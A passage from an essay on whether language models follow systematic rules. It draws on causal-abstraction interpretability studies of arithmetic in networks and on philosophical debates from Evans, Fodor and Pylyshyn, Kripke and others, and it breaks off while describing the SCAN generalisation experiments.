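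Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton passes through in one particular run. Bishop asks whether psychological states can be states of a computer. The weaker claim changes little for arithmetic, because the claim that a model adds in columns covers every sum we might give it, and a match on a single run can't establish that.

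### Matching interventions

Researchers can use ablation and patching to test what a neural network would have done if its internal states had been different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of implementation on such experiments, using a precise test called *causal abstraction*.

They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for working out each variable from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Two maps connect the models. The map τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The maps have to satisfy

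```
τ( Run(L after intervention i) ) = Run( H after intervention ω(i) )    for every permitted i
```

If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same answer as when we translate the change first and then run the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The account therefore also assigns each variable its own part of the network, and these parts cannot overlap.

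*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A network adds three single digits, a + b + c. We suspect that it first computes s = a + b and then s + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds s. To test this, we give the network 1, 2 and 3, whose sum is 6, but replace those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, s changes from 3 to 9 while c is still 3, so the network should answer 12.

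An answer of 12 would be encouraging, but this swap can't distinguish a + b from the other partial sums. Each number in the second run is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Other numbers separate the hypotheses. The table shows what the network should answer when the original input is 1, 2 and 3:

| What the neurons hold | Activity from 4, 5, 6 | Activity from 4, 6, 9 |
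|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

For this reason, the definition requires a match for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how often the network gives the predicted answer, a measure called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, all three versions of "add two first" fitted only partly. The version that adds a and b first fitted best, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and has no access to c while it processes b.

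They conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose describing the network with a combination of simple algorithms, each of which applies to some of the inputs. Such a description is between one algorithm and a bag of heuristics. The more inputs it is used to explain, the less accurate it tends to be. A description with no intermediate steps is perfectly faithful to any network that gets the right answers, but it leaves out how the network gets them.

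Since networks often spread one variable over many neurons, the 2025 account by Geiger and colleagues lets us first *translate* the network's activity into new coordinates. One example is a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find these two results in separate sets of neurons, but found them after rotating the coordinates. So whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow.

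### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every possible translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem needs a few further assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs.
- No layer may lose information about the input.
- Every layer must still be able to lead to every answer.
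- The steps of the algorithm must fit into the order of the network's layers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for most networks. Putnam's problem therefore comes back in a stronger form, because interventions were supposed to solve it.

Suppose we want to find carrying in a network that adds in some other way. If a layer still contains both numbers in some form, a complicated enough map can decode them, compute whether column addition would carry, and return the result as the network's "carry". When we change this carry, the map can find an internal state that leads the network to the answer we predicted. The interventions match our predictions perfectly, even though only the map computes the carry.

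The team also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With flexible non-linear maps, they matched a simple algorithm for this task almost perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. With linear maps, which include rotations, the match was almost perfect only after the model had learned the task.

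One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can perform less of the computation themselves. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but small networks trained to repeat sequences do, and a rule against non-linear maps would miss those encodings.

In their own reply, they accept the theorem but require more from an explanation. They think a network that matches an algorithm under some complicated map does implement it in a minimal sense, because we can use the match to control the network. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the comparison algorithm, the same algorithm should work for arrows pointing up and down. A map made to fit known examples gives us no reason to expect that it will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested a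 map on names absent from its training examples, it failed. Their reply seems better because it rules out the suspicious maps as useless for prediction, without assuming anything about how networks store information.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that stores the carry in addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second run into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found no variable that behaved this way using rotations, but they did find one using a slightly more flexible linear map. By the usual standard, the model would then have a carry.

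The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model, and deleting random dimensions had about as little effect. The map had joined two unrelated directions. Sums that need a carry differ from sums that don't along one of them, and moving along the other shifts the answer by 10. The map turned differences along the first into movement along the second, although the model itself doesn't seem to connect them. Using the same method, the researchers could make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10.

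Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. They add that models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these dimensions. A match under interventions is evidence of an algorithm only if the model's performance also depends on the matched parts, which is a reason to combine swaps with ablation.

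### Evans's test

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem without access to internal states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* recounts an example from W. V. Quine, in which boys at two Danish schools learn English from different grammars that permit exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars describe how every boy speaks, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it.

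In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell such cases apart. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains and criticises his proposal. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald", which combine to form 100 sentences. One theory lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21 axioms: ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and one states that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the thing its name refers to. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning.

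According to Evans, the theories imply different causes of a speaker's understanding. If the list describes the speaker correctly, that understanding depends on 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the shorter theory is right, it depends on 20 states, each of which helps to explain how the speaker responds to the ten sentences that share a word. Evidence about how speakers learn and lose sentences can decide between the theories. A speaker with the 20 states should understand new combinations of familiar words without further teaching. If such a speaker loses "John is bald" through illness or forgetting, they should tend to lose the other sentences about John, or the other sentences about being bald, at the same time.

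Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, states more generally that a mechanism embodies tacit knowledge of a rule if it plays the same role in causing one representation to lead to another as the rule plays in deriving a conclusion from premises. This is close to causal abstraction, though Evans and Davies had to rely on patterns of learning and loss, whereas researchers can now intervene.

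The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) also describes a case from Davies in which patterns of loss are misleading. A speaker stores all 100 sentence meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses ten sentences that share a word, just as if they depended on a common rule. But the nutrient supply contains no information about what the word means. Davies therefore adds a test of whether revising what the speaker takes one word to mean brings matching revisions in all the sentences that contain it. According to the post, this probably doesn't settle the matter, since someone might invent a similar counterexample for revision.

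### Wright's objections

Wright grants that patterns of learning and loss would be significant but doubts that they favour the 21 axioms. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single brain state underlies every sentence containing a certain name. This describes the same causes without assuming the speaker knows what the name refers to.

Another objection is that Evans assigns the speaker only 20 states for 21 axioms. The axiom without a state is the rule for combining names with predicates. Evans defines knowledge of a name by how the speaker would understand sentences containing it, given knowledge of the predicates, so a speaker who knows all the words already knows how to combine them. But the theory needs the combining rule, because without it the other 20 axioms don't give the meaning of any sentence. Wright also objects that Evans's account is circular, because it explains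 knowledge of names by knowledge of predicates and vice versa.

Wright's alternative is that we can explain how pigeons find their way home by first writing a program that would do it and then finding out how the bird embodies the program. The program's axioms need not correspond one to one with states of the bird. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this proposal presupposes the requirement it was meant to replace, that a theory mirror the causal structure of the speaker's ability. Miller seems to be right, at least on the question of which program the bird embodies, because many programs would bring a pigeon home and something about the bird has to determine which one it embodies.

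The missing state has an exact parallel in language models, where the answer with the most support wins but no single neuron implements this rule for combining heuristics. The rule is part of how the network is built, so researchers can't remove it by switching off neurons. A search for neurons will therefore always find the heuristics and miss the rule that combines them, which may make a model look more like an unordered bag of heuristics than it is.

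### What ablation shows about heuristic neurons

Ablation deliberately produces the kind of loss that Evans would have had to wait for. It also fits into the newer framework, because *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that analyzing what a component contributes to an effect is a special case of causal abstraction. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one heuristic, performance fell more on the problems that heuristic covered than on the others.

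The model's failures followed ranges of results, remainders and patterns of digits. A damaged lookup table or column method would not fail this way, so by Evans's standard we should ascribe to the model rules based on those features.

Removing a heuristic predicts failures less exactly than removing a state does in Evans's language, where each sentence depends on just two states and a speaker who loses either can no longer understand it. The model still solves most of the problems that the removed heuristic covers and fails some that it doesn't cover, so the test has to be statistical and measure how much more often the model fails on the covered problems.

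Davies's nutrients are less of a worry here because the neuron for results between 150 and 180 favours particular answers. It therefore carries information about the answer and isn't just something that all those problems need in order to run. Lindsey and colleagues came close to testing revision when, on one prompt, they replaced Claude's feature for 6 + 9 and the predicted year of a journal volume changed to match. A full test would make the same replacement in the tables of measurements and prices where the feature is also active, and check that every answer changes to match.

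The evidence about learning is the weakest. Nikankin's team saw heuristic neurons accumulate as Pythia-6.9B trained, but this accumulation doesn't show whether the model learned sums at about the same time when they share a rule.

A heuristic could pass Evans's test without being something the model believes. Evans thought that tacit rules of language are not beliefs, because a belief can serve any number of purposes. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, hide it from children or feed it to an enemy, whereas a tacit rule of grammar helps only with speaking and understanding. Claude's rules for addition look similarly isolated, since they didn't influence how it explained its answer. According to the blog post, tacit knowledge of this sort has no connection to reasons or justification and isn't knowledge at all. If so, showing that a model executes an algorithm for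 addition, by every test above, would not settle whether it is reasoning.

### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table for conversation, like the one Aaronson discusses, to show why a system's correct answers aren't enough to settle these questions. The machine's programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. To reply, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, however well it converses, because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose the lines.

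Block's machine does execute an algorithm, because finding a matching entry and printing what follows is a definite procedure that covers every input. A lookup table for sums likewise executes "find the entry for these two numbers". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out more generally that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A system therefore almost always executes some algorithm, and it is more useful to ask which one.

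An ensemble of heuristics differs from Block's machine because its parts are shared across problems. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 applies to more than 4,000 of the subtractions in the range that Nikankin and colleagues studied, while an entry in a table applies to only one. Several heuristics together can also answer a problem that nobody stored. Block's machine has no intermediate results to swap, because it prints the reply as soon as it finds the entry, whereas Claude seems to compute 4 + 5 on its way to (4 + 5) * 3. But the contrast would disappear if the ensemble needed a separate rule for every problem.

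### When are two procedures the same algorithm?

To say which algorithm a model executes, we need to know when two procedures count as the same one. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009), Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue that no single relation of sameness between programs captures the idea of an algorithm as what programs have in common when they differ only in unimportant ways. This is partly because people disagree about which differences are important, and the same person may judge differently for different purposes.

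Column addition in base 10 relies on 100 memorised sums, and 36 + 59 takes two columns. Someone who treats each pair of digits as a single digit, and so works in base 100, needs 10,000 memorised sums but can do 36 + 59 in one column by recalling 95. The instructions are the same except that 100 replaces 10. For two-digit numbers, this method is just a lookup table, though most people would call it the same algorithm in another base. It differs from a plain lookup table only for longer numbers, which it adds by using its table again in the next column and for which a plain table has no entry.

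Geiger and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with two small circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. One compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. The other compares the first pair, then computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. Its states still determine whether the second pair matches. For example, if the final answer is "same" and the first pair matches, the second pair must match too. A translation can therefore turn the second circuit into the first. If we allow that translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm by their definition.

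Many people would deny this, because nothing in the second circuit compares the second pair by itself. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. To set the result for the first pair by hand, we would have to rewrite the rule the second circuit uses to compute its final answer, so the supposed step is a poor explanation of how the circuit works.

The standard we choose determines what we should say about the models in the earlier studies. On a coarse standard, "find the last digit and the rough size separately, then take the number that fits both" is one algorithm, and Claude 3.5 Haiku executed it for 36 + 59. On a fine standard, the algorithm includes the specific ranges and remainders each unit responds to, so two training runs of the same model might produce different algorithms. On either standard, the method traced in Claude differs from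 column addition, which depends on carrying.

We face a similar choice when a network makes mistakes. Suppose it follows the comparison algorithm perfectly except for one pair of different shapes, which it treats as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements without error another algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, and we can call the odd response a mistake only by comparison with that algorithm.

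The same reasoning applies to models that add imperfectly. A list of exceptions could match all of GPT-J's wrong answers, but it would not lead us to expect most of them to be off by exactly ten. A method that determines the last digit separately from the rest would lead us to expect this, so it explains more about GPT-J than the list does, even though the list fits its answers better.

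## Why would reasoning require systematic rules?

A method that finds the last digit separately explains GPT-J's errors better than a list of exceptions, because such a list could fit any errors. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) makes the same kind of argument against neural networks as models of the mind. It argues that people's abilities to think come in related groups, and that a theory that would allow any collection of abilities, related or not, can't explain why.

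Their opponents were *connectionists*, who wanted to model thought with networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Language models are much larger networks of the same broad kind, so the argument is relevant to them too.

### Two ways to infer A from "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines. The classical one writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. It gets A from "A and B", and by the same operation it gets "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B", with a connection that excites another node labelled "A". We could change these labels and the machine would run as before, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does.

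Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two requirements. First, its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts, so the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that arrangement. They mean this literally, so the parts must correspond to something physical, and their structure must cause the system's behaviour.

In other ways the definition is loose. A classical system can carry out many operations at once, combine the effects of several rules, and let the choice between rules depend on continuous quantities. The rules don't even have to preserve truth, since Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for rules that preserve plausibility or "heuristic value". So an ensemble of heuristics that is parallel, weighted and sometimes wrong can still qualify, as long as its rules respond to the structure of what they represent.

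### The argument step by step

Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*, and they find it in thought and inference as well as in language. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

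1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can infer it from "P and Q".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it holds.
3. Classical systems explain it as a matter of law, because both thoughts have the same parts and one operation handles both inferences.
4. A network either has representations with such parts, and processes that respond to them, or it doesn't.
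5. If it doesn't, nothing prevents it from having one ability without the other, so it leaves systematicity unexplained.
6. If it does, it is a classical system that happens to run on a network, and the classical description does the explaining.
7. So networks offer no alternative to the classical account of thought.

A connectionist could build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this merely stipulates systematicity. A theory also needs a mechanism that produces it, and the only one they knew of was classical.

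Even at its strongest, the argument concerns what minds are actually like. Queloz (2025) points out in *Explainability Through Systematicity* that Fodor thought a mind able to grasp only one of the two thoughts was conceivable, but that none seem to exist. The argument therefore doesn't show that anything that reasons *must* be systematic. Gareth Evans, whose test for tacit rules came up earlier, held a view closer to that. According to his *generality constraint*, we can credit someone with the thought that John is happy only if they could also think that John is tall, or that he has any other property they have a conception of. On this view, a system that could handle only one fact about John would not be thinking about John.

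Evans thought that someone who thinks that John is happy and later that Harry is happy exercises the same ability twice, and that this is enough to give thoughts a structure. He didn't infer that we think in inner symbols, so his standard is easier for a network to meet. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 comes closer to a reusable ability than to an inner symbol.

### Where an ensemble of heuristics falls

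Step 5 seems to apply to an ensemble of heuristics. A model could have neurons for results between 150 and 180 but none for results between 180 and 210, and nothing in its design would rule out the gap. Some of the gaps in earlier experiments look like the ones Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. For example, Gemma 2 2B added more accurately when the longer number came first, which is the arithmetic equivalent of understanding "John loves the girl" better than "the girl loves John".

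They also discuss a proposal to represent John-who-loves and John-who-is-loved as two unrelated features. A system built that way could easily have one feature and lack the other. One of the neurons Llama uses for 226 – 68 responds only to the remainder of the second number, so it doesn't contribute the same information about 68 in 68 – 26, where 68 comes first.

Networks that learn modular addition seem to be a small counterexample to the claim that only classical systems can produce systematicity. In the idealised model of these networks, a formula that works for one pair of numbers must, mathematically, work for every pair. Yet each number is represented as a position on a circle, which doesn't contain other representations as parts in the way that "A and B" contains "A". But addition is an easy case because the order of the numbers makes no difference, so the network never has to keep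 track of which came first.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could also answer that nothing about networks in general forced these networks to learn circles, since the same kind of network can memorise a table. That is a good reply if we want to explain why all human minds are systematic, but what a trained model has learned matters more to whether that model is systematic than what another might have learned.

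### Structure without separate parts

Paul Smolensky tried to avoid both step 5 and step 6 with representations that have structure but no separate parts. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, represents each *role* in a structure, such as the one who loves, and each *filler*, such as John, as a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, an operation called the *tensor product*. It then adds up the results for all the roles. Here is an invented example that leaves out the verb:

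```
John  = (1, 2)      Mary  = (3, 1)
lover = (1, 1)      loved = (1, −1)

John as lover      Mary as loved      both together
   1   1              3  −3              4  −2
   2   2       +      1  −1       =      3   1
```

If Mary loves John instead, the four units hold 4 and 2 in the first row and 3 and −1 in the second. No unit belongs to John or to Mary, but the network can still recover who loves whom. To find the lover, it adds the two numbers in each row and halves the sum, which gives (3, 1), or Mary. To find the loved one, it subtracts the second number in each row from the first and halves the difference, which gives (1, 2), or John.

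In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the constituents are not really there. The tape contains an "A" whenever it contains "A and B", but the list for John appears nowhere among the four units, and something absent can't cause anything. This objection is fair if a part has to be a separate physical thing, but weaker if the issue is what the system's behaviour depends on, because a later layer can recover John in one step and act on the result. Researchers could test this by swapping Mary in as the lover and checking whether the answer changes to match.

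### Do classical systems guarantee systematicity?

A classical system can also have gaps. Suppose its grammar allows "John" only before the verb and "the girl" only after it. The system can build "John loves the girl" from reusable parts but can't build "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation assumes a grammar in which both are noun phrases that can go in either place, but the definition of a classical system doesn't require one.

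Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, argues that classical and connectionist theories both rely on arbitrary assumptions of this kind. Either theory implies that thought is systematic if the right assumptions are added, but Aizawa denies that implying a fact is enough to explain it. Geocentric astronomers, for example, could derive the motions of the planets with enough adjustments, without explaining them.

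If Aizawa is right, step 3 is false as it stands. The argument keeps some force, though, because a single assumption about noun phrases covers every sentence with a subject and an object, while a network with an unstructured node for each thought needs a separate assumption for each pair of related thoughts.

Step 1 is open to doubt too. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) observes that most of the debate has concerned whether connectionists can explain systematicity without building a classical system. Phillips and Halford argue that the debate depends on how systematic people are, which is a question for experiments. Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mainly on examples that seemed obvious to them. They grant that the systematicity of animals is an empirical question, but consider it about as secure as any premise in the field. They wouldn't expect to find an animal that could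 learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They also acknowledge exceptions in language. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", and "John and Mary are friends" doesn't yield "John are friends".

The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follow the rules of English but which most readers can't understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory, and noted that people can easily follow the long sentence about the house that Jack built. They were again distinguishing competence from performance, which makes their claim about people hard to refute with errors alone.

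Phillips and Halford take their data to support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of human generalisation. In their simulations, two widely used kinds of network generalised less well than people, but networks based on tensor products overcame this limitation. The results support the premise that people are systematic but cast doubt on the conclusion that only a classical system could be systematic.

### Six properties of a language of thought

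Fodor's name for the inner symbol system was the *language of thought*. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, defend it with evidence from perception, infants, animals and quick intuitive judgement. They describe six properties that a language-like format tends to have, which the table applies to language models:

| Property | Example | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
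| Discrete constituents | Deleting "square" from "pink square object" leaves "pink" intact | Representations of separate items that can change one at a time |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same whether he loves or is loved | The same representation of 68 in 226 – 68 and 68 – 26 |
| Predicate-argument structure | "Mary is tall" applies "tall" to Mary | Parts that combine into a claim, where a single unit for the whole claim would not count |
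| Logical operators | "Not", "and", "or", "if" | One "not" that works on any claim |
| Inferential promiscuity | From "A or B" and "not A", get B automatically | Contents that many processes can use without writing out steps |
| Abstract content | "Bottle", with no particular shape or colour | Categories that don't depend on details |

The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Claude uses its feature for 6 and 9 in tables of measurements and in journal citations, which is some evidence of promiscuity. Llama's arithmetic neurons work for symbols, words and code, so their content is fairly abstract. But neurons tied to the second number count against role-filler independence, and none of the logic circuits isolates a single representation of "or" or "not".

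Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't require all six properties. They treat the properties as partly independent scales on which a format can be more or less language-like, and they leave open whether every such format is fully systematic. They predict that the properties cluster, so that finding some of them in a representation makes the others more likely. Researchers can test this prediction in a model. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also think Smolensky's method fails on role-filler independence, because the original elements lose their identity in the product.

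Their version is more modest than the 1988 argument and easier to defend. They accept that a mind may contain other formats, including some that resemble deep neural networks, and reject only the claim that these can account for everything that looks like a language of thought. Their version gives no reason to expect a clear line between systems that reason and systems that don't.

### Acting in accord with a rule and following it

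People who say that reasoning is rule-following usually mean more than that it accords with rules, as a planet's orbit accords with Kepler's laws. The classical view also requires more than this, but less than critics have assumed. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a classical machine needs explicit symbols to work on but doesn't need explicit rules, because its whole program can be built into its wiring. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues likewise describe rules of inference that are built into the system but that it never represents.

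Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why a reasoner at some point has to move from premises to conclusion without consulting another rule. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, "if A and B are true, then Z is true". The Tortoise then asks why he should accept Z given all three. Each rule that Achilles writes down becomes one more premise, and the Tortoise never reaches Z.

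We can't conclude that an ensemble of heuristics isn't reasoning merely because no neuron explicitly represents the rule for subtraction. In a classical machine with its program built into the wiring, no part explicitly represents the rule either.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Some philosophers think reasoning requires more than the right transitions. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, treats inference as a psychological process in which someone moves from one belief to another, whether or not the move is justified. In an example from his work, you remember that it rained last night, you know that if it rained the streets are wet, and you conclude that they are wet. One belief can also cause another without any inference, as when thinking about rain reminds you of an umbrella. To distinguish the two cases, Boghossian proposed the *Taking Condition*,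 under which inferring involves the thinker "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that (quoted in Hlobil, *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*).

The condition that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion explains why a calculator doesn't infer anything, since a calculator doesn't take its premises to support anything. But the condition also raises the regress from Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles." If taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, that belief seems to be another premise. The reasoner would then have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end.

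*Inference without Regress* tries to keep the condition. On its account, someone who understands the propositions well enough can see that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and needs no further knowledge to draw it. This account works best for logically valid arguments. It is less clear how it would cover a detective's conclusion, which could be false even if all the clues are genuine.

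Wright (2012) would drop the taking condition, and supports this by comparing inference with rational action. The comparison has some force, since someone who catches a falling cup does so for a reason but has no time to judge that the reason supports the catch. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* also denies that a thinker has to represent the support. It allows that a thinker may have to treat the premises as supporting the conclusion, but only in the trivial sense of inferring the conclusion from them.

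Boghossian himself describes cases that challenge the condition. An adult may reach the conclusion about wet streets at once, apparently without thinking about support. A child playing hide-and-seek spots a playmate's bicycle and draws a conclusion from it. If these count as inferences, then either the taking can be less demanding or inference doesn't need it. Requiring a language model to have an explicit thought about support would therefore set a standard that much quick human inference doesn't meet.

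### Plus and quus

Suppose we settle that following a rule needs no explicit thought about it. There is still the question of which rule someone is following. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Faced with 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*:

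```
x quus y  =  x + y    if x and y are both less than 57
          =  5        otherwise
```

Every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus, and if they meant quus they should now have answered 5. Saying that they followed instructions, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together, doesn't settle which rule they meant, because the sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or something that differs from it for large heaps.

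Kripke raises several difficulties for the natural reply that the person was always disposed to answer 125. Dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime, so they can't settle what the person means for all numbers. Some are also dispositions to make mistakes. A pupil who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to write 85 for 36 + 59, and we can call that a mistake only if we already know that the pupil means plus. Finally, dispositions determine what someone will answer, but not what a rule requires them to answer.

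All of this applies to machines. A calculator can handle only so many digits and can break, and we decide which of its outputs are malfunctions by what its designers intended. Nobody designed Llama's way of adding, so we can't appeal to a designer's intentions about carrying or remainders.

Looking inside a network helps narrow down which function it computes. A network that computed quus would need a mechanism that responds to numbers of 57 or more, and researchers could search for one. In principle, they could search a brain for one too. But no finite mechanism, in a brain or a computer, settles what the right answer is for numbers too long for it to process. Kripke's problem is therefore no reason to say that people follow rules and language models don't.

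We can still use behaviour to judge which description is more useful. Barman and colleagues found a sudden collapse beyond the trained length, which resembles quus more than addition with an occasional slip. This is evidence about which rule best explains the answers, but it would not persuade Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person meant.

### Systematic bodies of thought

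Queloz thinks the argument over Fodor and Pylyshyn has hidden an older and more demanding idea. Queloz calls the structure inside a single thought, such as "John loves Mary", *microsystematicity*. The older idea, *macrosystematicity*, is about how well many thoughts fit together. A body of thought is more systematic in this sense if it is consistent, its claims support one another, it leaves no important gaps, general principles cover the particular cases, and those principles are few. These aims can conflict, since covering more cases may require more principles.

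Some consistency seems necessary for thinking about a world at all. A stick looks straight in the air and bent when half of it is under water. Someone who saw no problem in judging it both rigidly straight and rigidly bent would not be treating these as two appearances of one stick. Queloz concludes that a thinker has to strive for consistency, though it needn't always succeed. For a language model, striving means reliably tending to produce consistent output and to correct contradictions, which requires no desires or consciousness.

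Systematic thought also helps people to understand a claim, decide whether to accept it, criticise it and teach it. How much of it we need therefore depends on the model, what its output is for, and who will use it. A judge's decisions should follow from principles that apply equally to similar cases, but someone who wants a few lines of code or an entertaining fact can do without such principles. Queloz thought that the models of mid-2025 were still not systematic enough for the more demanding uses, because they could contradict in one conversation what they had asserted in another.

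This is a sensible answer to how systematic we should want a model to be, but it helps less in deciding whether the model reasons, which shouldn't depend on who is using it. Only the point about the stick bears directly on that question, and it requires little of the mechanism. An ensemble of heuristics could meet the requirement if its answers were consistent enough and it corrected the ones that weren't. A column method with one wrong entry in its addition table could fail to meet it, for example by giving both 36 + 59 = 94 and 95 – 59 = 36.

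### What the classical view bundles together

People who say that reasoning requires systematic rules may be asking for structured representations, for general rules, or for a reasoner guided by the rules. A system can meet any one of these demands without meeting all of them. Block's conversation machine stores sentences made of words, but it has no general rule that uses their structure. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, so one procedure covers every pair of numbers on its scales, but no length contains symbols as parts. A pocket calculator has structured numerals and a general rule for adding them, but it doesn't treat anything as support for its answer.

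Each demand also requires different evidence about a language model. To test for structured representations, researchers can check whether the model uses the same internal representation of 68 wherever 68 appears in a problem. A general rule should keep working on problems unlike those in training. Guidance is the hardest to test, since researchers must show that the model gives an answer because it treats something as a reason for that answer. Claude's inaccurate account of carrying the 1 can't show this.

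## How systematic are language models when tested?

Researchers can test how general a model's rules are from its answers alone. They began doing this before anyone had traced arithmetic through a language model, and the results have changed considerably as models have improved.

### What an ensemble should get wrong

An ensemble of heuristics and a general algorithm can have the same average score, but we should expect them to fail on different problems. An algorithm for word problems follows the same steps whether the problem is about twelve apples or seventeen pens, so its accuracy should hardly vary between problems with the same structure. An ensemble may have better rules for one than for the other.

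Problem length should also affect a learned procedure and an ensemble of heuristics differently. A pupil who knows a procedure but slips on 1% of steps will get about 82% of 20-step problems right and 67% of 40-step ones. An ensemble might do better than that at every length common in its training, but its accuracy might then drop sharply on slightly longer problems.

A heuristic ensemble's errors should also cluster on problems where few rules apply. This prediction is hard to test because, as Llama's errors suggested, many rules can apply to a problem and still favour the right answer too weakly. We can't tell from the problem alone how strongly they favour it.

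### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument into an experiment. Their data set, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions:

```
jump left                             LTURN JUMP
turn left twice                       LTURN LTURN
jump opposite left and walk thrice    LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
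```

Recurrent networks are an older type of model that reads a command one word at a time. The best one trained on a random four-fifths of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. One network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of all commands.

Two harder tests used a rule to split the commands into training and test sets. In the first, training covered sequences of up to 22 actions and the test required 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2%, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

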